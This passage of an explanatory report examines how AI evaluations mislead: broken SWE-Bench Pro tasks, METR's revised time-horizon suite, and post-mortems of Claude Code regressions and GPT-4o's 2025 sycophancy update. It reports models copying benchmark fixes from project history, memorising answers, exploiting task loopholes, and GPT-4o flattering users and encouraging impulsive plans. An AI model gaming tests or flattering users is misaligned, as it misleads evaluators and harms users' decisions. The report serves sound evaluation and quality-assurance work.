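The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another test required a wrong answer, so a model that implemented the feature correctly would fail. The developers of the program flipt had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark used their tests from before they corrected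 the mistake.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

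The faults included lenient tests and misleading instructions, as well as the familiar strict tests and missing requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two.

The engineers and agents disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures could be too low because the reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged. OpenAI could have checked the filter by having engineers review a random sample of the other 445 tasks. If they had found no faults in a sample of 60, for example, the filter would probably have missed faults in no more than 5% of the 445, or about 22 tasks.

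### Passing 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but part of the increase may come from different test limits. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% on medium reasoning, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under those limits but 42.7% in the paper's main results, which apparently had no cost limit.

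Claude Mythos 5 got the 80.3% score by passing 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones.

Lenient tests can explain at most 69 of those passes, because the engineers considered leniency the main fault in only 69 tasks. In the other passes, at least 36, Mythos 5 may have guessed some of the unstated requirements or remembered some fixes. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it marked the model's Pro score with a warning about memorization. Models could also copy answers during the test. The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models had taken the fix from the project's history.

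Comparing scores on the public tasks with scores on the 858 held-back tasks could help measure the effect of memorization, though the two sets use different projects and may differ in difficulty.

It is also impossible to work out how well Mythos 5 did on the 482 sound tasks. It could have passed anywhere from 338 of them (70%), if it passed all 249 broken tasks, to all 482, if it passed only 105 broken ones. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a list of the broken tasks for others to compare with Mythos 5's results. It released its reviewers' labels in 2024 but, as Ganhotra points out, not for either audit in 2026. He argues that every leaderboard should come with audit results, known hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a separate score for any cleaner subset.

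The labels would also let outsiders check for bias, because OpenAI was judging a test it competed on. Sina's *双标?!* ("Double standards?!", 2026), a Chinese news article, reported complaints that OpenAI had rejected Pro just after Grok 4.5 overtook it. The suspicion is understandable, but the LessWrong audit had found similar faults in February, and a reader who later audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

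### What developers use now

Neither the SWE-bench team nor the SWE-Bench Pro team appears to have published a formal reply to OpenAI's audits. The SWE-bench website still describes Verified as a set "for reliable evaluation", although the SWE-bench team has since released other benchmarks, including ProgramBench in May 2026. The reader who audited all of Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply.

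AI developers have not agreed on a replacement. Anthropic still reported both Verified and Pro in June. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report from August, used Pro but changed the test environment so that agents could not read the answers in the project's history. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark in October that grades design and thoroughness as well as using hidden tests. It builds on an earlier version in which open-source maintainers wrote criteria for code they would accept.

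The choice of benchmark can change which product looks best. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its index. With that change, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

Companies also report scores on private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. A private set is harder to leak, but outsiders cannot check it for the kinds of faults they found in SWE-bench.

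### Checking a private set

A company that keeps its golden set private has to look for these faults itself. SWE-bench Verified still had faults after its initial expert review, so the team also needs to check real outputs, both failures and passes.

Suppose a product passes 170 of 200 cases. Experts review the 30 failures and find that 12 of the answers were right. Correcting only these would raise the score from 85% to 91%. But the experts also review 50 randomly chosen passes and find four wrong answers, which suggests about 14 among all 170. The corrected score is then about 84%, close to the original because the roughly 26 grading errors nearly cancel out.

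The estimate is rough because the experts read only 50 passes. About four to 33 of the 170 answers could be wrong, so the true score could be between about 75% and 89%. The team should review all the passes on high-harm cases, where even one wrong answer matters.

The team should repeat the check when a new model arrives, because the grading faults in CORE-Bench only showed up with a stronger agent. Agents can do the first screening, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

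OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test sets and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps AI developers find the files and remove them from training data. The string only works if developers look for it. If the system under test is an agent, the team should also keep the expected answers where the agent cannot read them. An agent that can open old versions of the files can still find answers deleted from the current ones.

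## METR's time horizon suite: what a new version does to a trend

When a team repairs or replaces faulty tasks, its new scores no longer measure quite the same thing as its old ones. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, made such a change to the tasks behind one of the most widely quoted trends in AI. It ran a few models on both versions and published the results.

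The measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

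p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person needs, and agents usually finish much faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed another third.

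### From version 1.0 to 1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes an update that expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Of the revised tasks, 27 had their definition changed, 13 had their human time changed, and 13 had both changed. Most of the revised or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. Only 102 tasks stayed unchanged, less than half of the new suite. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering rules, this version would have been 2.0.

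The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the rest are estimates. In the old suite, it had measured times for six of the 14.

METR also switched its harness from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR remeasured only 14 of the original 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the code that lets a model use tools, and some models had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. METR ran two models, o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4, on the new tasks with the old harness before they were withdrawn. The version 1.1 estimates for these two models therefore reflect the new tasks but not the new harness.

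### A steeper trend

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The table gives some of them in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
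| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The 57% fall may reflect only a small change in how many tasks GPT-4 solved. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. The success curve is nearly flat in that range, so a slight change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. For the same reason, raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

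Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. METR reports it as a doubling time, the number of days in which the horizon of the leading models doubles:

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, the horizon grew about 4.6-fold a year on the old version and 6.9-fold on the new one. The first row hardly changes, but that is weak evidence of stability because METR had no new measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both columns.

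The two versions also cover slightly different sets of models, which could explain part of the change. METR measured the March 2023 GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released 986 days apart, on both versions. Between these two models, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes on version 1.0, a doubling every 172 days, and from 3.5 to 320 minutes on version 1.1, a doubling every 151 days. So the trend gets steeper even with the same two models, though by less than in METR's full fit.

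The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two versions share many tasks, so their estimates should differ by less than the interval allows. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

The choice of starting year changed the estimated doubling time more than the new version did. On version 1.0, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened the doubling time by 56 days, whereas switching to version 1.1 shortened it by 34 days for the trend since 2023. Some readers took the new version as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part of the update. Tenfold growth a year means doubling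 about every 110 days, but version 1.0 already gave 109 days for models since 2024.

### Separating the tasks from the harness

METR changed the tasks and the harness at the same time, so it needed bridge runs to separate their effects. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new harnesses, and three of those models on the new tasks with both harnesses. The time horizon estimates are in minutes.

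| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, the new harness lowered o3's time horizon estimate from 94 minutes to 78 (17%). The new tasks then raised it to 119 (53%). If METR had changed the tasks first, the tasks would have added 23% and the harness 3%. The size of each effect depends on the order, but the new tasks account for more than the whole net rise in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

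The point estimates support only limited conclusions because their uncertainty is large. The confidence intervals for o3 are 49–171, 39–150, 72–192 and 73–201 minutes, and each contains all four point estimates. METR therefore also compared the scores task by task. On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria. METR attributes this to the scaffold, including the prompts, which changed along with the harness.

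On the new tasks, the scaffold no longer made a difference to o3's results. METR may have repaired the tasks on which the scaffold mattered, or the change may be due to chance, and one model's results aren't enough to tell which.

The other models do not show a consistent pattern either. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer with Inspect, yet its average scores did not differ significantly between the harnesses. For GPT-4o, changing only the harness or only the tasks gives a horizon of about 6 minutes, so it is impossible to tell which contributed more to its fall. METR concludes that the harness caused a relatively small share of the changes overall, which fits the results for o3 better than those for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate barely moved with either change, so it does not help determine which mattered more.

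A company that changes its golden set and harness at the same time can use the same design. Running two or three models on all four combinations of old and new set and harness is enough to reveal a large effect. Measuring a small effect would require more models and a case-by-case comparison.

### The March correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fitting program should have found the values of h and β that best matched the results, but it also penalised large values of β (a form of regularization), which made every curve a little too shallow. METR explained in a later note that this tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. The mistake therefore probably made the trend look slightly too steep in both versions. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

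METR did not have to rerun any model, because it had stored the result of every attempt. The system, tasks, grader and harness had not changed, so a run record covering only those four would not have explained the new figures. A run record also needs to include the version of the analysis code.

METR kept the label "1.1" and recorded the correction in a dated list of updates, so anyone citing a version 1.1 estimate also has to give the date. The January figures in the tables above predate the correction. After the May update, METR's own explanatory page still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the version 1.0 estimate.

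Even without mistakes, the fitted curve can lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, that horizon fell to 9 hours. Removing those few failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, almost doubled to more than two hours.

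### Running out of hard tasks

A test set is saturated when the best systems pass so much of it that their scores no longer separate them. A time horizon suite reaches this point when a model solves most of the longest tasks. The task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50% is then near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

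Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive the estimate becomes. Its horizons of 12 hours at 50% and roughly 70 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.6. If its success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 55% and the slope stayed the same, its 50% horizon would rise by about 40%, to about 17 hours.

The long tasks added in version 1.1 narrowed the uncertainty only briefly. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate on version 1.0 and 2.3 times on version 1.1. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early March the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper limit was more than five times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its release.

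On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

Running the same tasks more often would not help much, because an agent usually gets the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, while the simple model predicted about 60%.

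In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. Saturation also affects forecasts that use the data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects when AI will handle a workweek or a workyear of software tasks, leaves out the strongest models, those with time horizons above 16 hours.

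METR released a newer suite on 20 November 2026 with the paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

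The original chart showed a doubling about every seven months, but both articles say four, which is close to the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023. Compared with four months, 3.6 months suggests that little has changed, but compared with seven it suggests that progress has almost doubled in speed. Neither comparison is sound without bridge runs, because the tasks and the periods differ.

### What outsiders can recompute

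METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs for versions 1.0 and 1.1. The two versions share 155 tasks, but METR retested the models for version 1.1, so some of the difference between the estimates comes from variation between runs.

Others can use these data to test METR's assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve predicted held-out results better and moved some estimates outside METR's confidence intervals, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also warn that longer tasks may not follow the same relationship, so newer suites need the same check.

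The human times are also uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the tasks are half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is too long by the same factor and the slope of the trend stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

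METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, so outsiders cannot inspect them, but the split between public and private tasks allows one check for leaked answers. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at this type of task, in which case its skill at a few tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

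## Claude Code and GPT-4o: faults the release tests missed

In the SWE-bench and METR cases, scores moved partly because of the tests. In two product releases, the test results looked fine but the product got worse for users. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes that harmed Claude Code, its coding agent. A year earlier, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. Both companies had tested the changes first and later explained what went wrong. Their accounts describe the events in detail but contain almost no test scores.

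### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces about six weeks of complaints to these changes:

| Change | Start | End | Affected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April (version 2.1.101) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
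| Prompt line limiting length | 16 April | 20 April (version 2.1.116) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The models stayed the same, and so did the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls them. A company that tested Opus 4.6 through the API during these weeks would have found nothing wrong, even if its programmers were struggling with Claude Code.

Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that a dialog told users about the change and let them opt out.

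Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, perhaps only because people often keep the default. After more complaints, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

The bug came from an attempt to save computing time. With each request, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for its edits remain available. The server keeps a temporary copy, or cache, of text it has already processed, which expires when the user is inactive. If a user returned after more than an hour, the server would have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, to shorten the first request.

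Instead, the program deleted everything except the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of why it had done things, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also made the cached copies useless. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowance faster than expected.

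The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The trial covered one bug that Anthropic already knew about, so it does not show how many others the reviewer would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

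Anthropic added the prompt line because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of tests and released the line with Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one (ablation), this time with a wider range of tests. In one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the length limit.

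InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls this a 3% drop in quality, but the figure comes from one evaluation, which Anthropic does not name. At a pass rate of 90%, a team needs almost 800 cases to detect a 3-point fall reliably, though chance is a less likely explanation here because both models' scores dropped.

InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the two limits on word count. Anthropic may have removed the limits and left other wording with a similar effect.

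### GPT-4o and sycophancy

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. OpenAI had discussed the risk before the April 2025 update, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says no test in the release process measured it.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

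Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

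The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped to train the model. If people tend to reward flattery, their ratings would make the model more flattering and then make it look better in the test. A larger test would have measured this preference more precisely without showing that it was a problem. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

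The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Faults in the servers

A product can also get worse even when its model, prompt and code are unchanged. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs in the systems that run the company's models.

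On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers raised that share, which peaked two days later at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before it.

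In late August, a configuration error on one type of server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Around the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each next word. The rewrite exposed a bug that sometimes excluded the most probable word. Anthropic had removed a December 2024 workaround that hid the bug, because it thought the underlying problem was fixed. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

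Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and had first deployed changes to small "canary" groups. The tests did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A small golden set would have had little chance of finding the routing error early on, when 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers. On average, a run of 200 independent cases would have included one or two misrouted requests, and the score would have fallen by less than a point even if they all failed. A test on a separate server would not have been exposed to the error.

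### Which faults a new test case would have caught

The faults fall into five types, and adding cases to the golden set helps with some much more than others.

| Type of fault | Example | Would a new golden case have caught it? | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss seen but misjudged | Lower reasoning effort | No, the tests had already found the loss | A limit on losses, set beforehand, and a controlled trial |
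| A state missing from the set | Session idle for an hour | Yes, with the public build and customers' settings | Monitoring of cache use |
| A suite too narrow | Length limit | Yes, one in the broader suite did | The broader suite for every prompt change |
| A behaviour nobody chose to test | Sycophancy | Yes, if someone had thought of it | Experts with the power to delay a release |
| A fault in serving | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Probably not before release | Repeated tests on the live service and user reports |

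For reasoning effort, the average may have hidden a larger loss on difficult work. Suppose 80% of coding tasks are easy and pass as often as before, while the pass rate on the other 20% falls from 60% to 45%. The overall score drops by only 3 points, but a programmer who mostly uses the tool for hard problems loses a quarter of the successful results on them. This is only a possible explanation, because Anthropic has not published a breakdown by difficulty. A team can guard against such a loss by setting a separate limit for hard tasks before it sees the results. Someone still has to decide how much quality to give up for a shorter wait, and users are the best source of evidence on that.

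Testing for the idle-session bug requires a multi-turn session rather than a single question and answer. The harness would start a session, let the model do some work, move the clock forward by more than an hour and then send several more messages. The grader could check that the requests Claude Code sends still contain the reasoning from the new turns. This is more reliable than judging the answers, since a strong model may finish the task even after losing part of its reasoning. The test should also run with more than one combination of settings. Testing the public build alone did not expose the bug, because the display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

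Anthropic already had a suitable evaluation for the length limit but did not run it before the release. Running every evaluation for every change is expensive, so teams often choose a subset based on what they expect a change to affect. The text an agent writes between tool calls may be part of how it works through a problem, which would explain why shortening it hurt the results, even though a word limit looks like a matter of style. Anthropic wrote the instruction to address a habit of Opus 4.7, but it also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A team should therefore test a shared prompt on every model that receives it.

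Sycophancy is easy to test once someone decides to do so. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives a model both sides of a personal conflict, one at a time, with each person asking who was in the wrong. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is asking. The two answers are enough to show this, so the test does not need a model judge.

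OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test for it. An auditor can look for this kind of gap without knowing which faults to expect, by checking which cases test each of the company's written requirements. This would not help with a behaviour that nobody has written a rule about. The first sign of such a behaviour may well be an experienced tester's unease.

An absolute veto for testers could also block many good releases if testers often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI does not say how often this had happened with earlier updates. A reasonable compromise is to let an objection delay the release while the testers collect examples and turn them into test cases. If the old and new versions do equally well on those cases, the product owner can go ahead with better evidence than a general impression.

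### Staged release and live monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users before everyone else. A soak period is a minimum time at one stage, so that slower problems can appear. If OpenAI had given its update to 1% of users from Thursday to Sunday, it would have reached about 5 million weekly users instead of 500 million. But this stage might not have revealed the problem, since OpenAI had already A/B tested the model on a small group and the results looked good. The company would also have needed to measure something other than whether users liked the answers.

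Random assignment makes a staged release more informative. Anthropic could have given half of a group of users medium effort and the other half high effort, then compared how often people complained, corrected the model or gave up on a task. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell a real decline from the usual variation in complaints, a difficulty Anthropic reports in both of its accounts. In 2026 the three changes also reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

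To sort complaints by cause, a company can attach a technical record to each one, like the run record of a test. The record should include the product version, model, prompt version, reasoning effort and server type. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to link the complaints to its recent changes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not submitted as feedback.

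Some live measures work without anyone reading conversations or knowing the right answer. A sudden rise in cache misses after idle periods might have exposed the Claude Code bug. Anthropic's deployment process now includes a check for unexpected characters, which should catch Thai words in English answers. Such measures work best for faults that leave a distinctive trace, and would be less useful for sycophancy because a flattering answer can look technically normal.

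Customers can also monitor a product. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that it was reasoning less deeply. These symptoms broadly match the faults Anthropic described, although Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims and a change in the type of work can also alter such figures.

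A company that uses Claude Code in an automated process has more reason to do this, because nobody is watching each step. It can run a small golden set of coding jobs every night on its installed version. Comparing the results with a stored baseline from before 4 March might have revealed the lower reasoning effort, but not the idle-session bug unless the jobs included a long pause.

### Whether the promised changes worked

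After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence came from testers' judgement and the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try models early and announce even subtle updates.

There is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out in August, about three months later. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the card's results on a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, about 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145, where lower is better. In an early trial with live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The similar figures suggest that the fixed set reflected real use fairly well. But OpenAI made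 both measurements, and GPT-5 was a new model, so the improvement cannot be credited to the release process alone.

The company also used such a test for a later change in GPT-5's personality. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an announcement that the model would become "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement doesn't give the scores or the smallest increase the tests could have detected.

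In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had said in May that its research on this subject was not yet part of the release process. The addendum compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, and reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

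Outside evidence is less favourable. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, calls the testing described in the GPT-5 system card "woefully inadequate" for behaviour that could lead to tragedies. It bases this on legal filings against OpenAI, which present one side of a dispute. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found agreement and flattery on average across 30 tasks, but the average combines GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2, so it does not show how much the newer model contributed.

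*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compares the same models in their public chat interfaces and through the default API, and finds different levels of sycophancy. A developer who tests only through the API could therefore get a good score that does not reflect what people see in the chat product. This problem also applies to Claude Code.

After the server bugs, Anthropic promised improvements including more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. It had needed weeks to find those bugs in 2025, but in 2026 it could confirm immediately that the API and the servers were not causing the complaints. The new checks may have helped, though Anthropic does not say how it ruled the servers out. They did not protect Claude Code, whose faults were in a different part of the product.

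In April 2026, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code and to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised soak periods, broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might reduce intelligence. These measures match the faults well, but the company does not appear to have published results showing whether they have prevented new ones.

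### How common such failures are

In 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat ran several surveys that asked companies about AI products that passed their tests and then failed. In results published in July, half of 157 enterprises said that in the past year they had released an agent or another language-model feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure for customers, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). A quarter said it had happened more than once. Only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic.

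Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen such a failure in the past 12 months. The August survey had 140 respondents, who were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and 53% of them made the final decision on buying AI products. People who have had a bad experience may be more willing to answer a survey about reliability, so the 61% cannot be taken as the rate among companies in general.

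The figure from the October survey was lower. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, reports that 42% of respondents who test before release said failures had slipped through, and that about half of those reached customers. Kota also gives a range of 42% to 52% across the surveys, which leaves out August's 61%. If October's figures mean that about 21% of these respondents had a customer-facing failure, the drop from 61% in two months is too large to be a real improvement, because the two surveys' 12-month periods mostly overlap. Different respondents or a differently worded question more likely explain the drop.

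None of these figures is a failure rate per release. A company that had one failure across 200 changes in a year counts the same as one that had one failure across two changes.

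## Fibresolve: updating an authorised medical device against a locked test set

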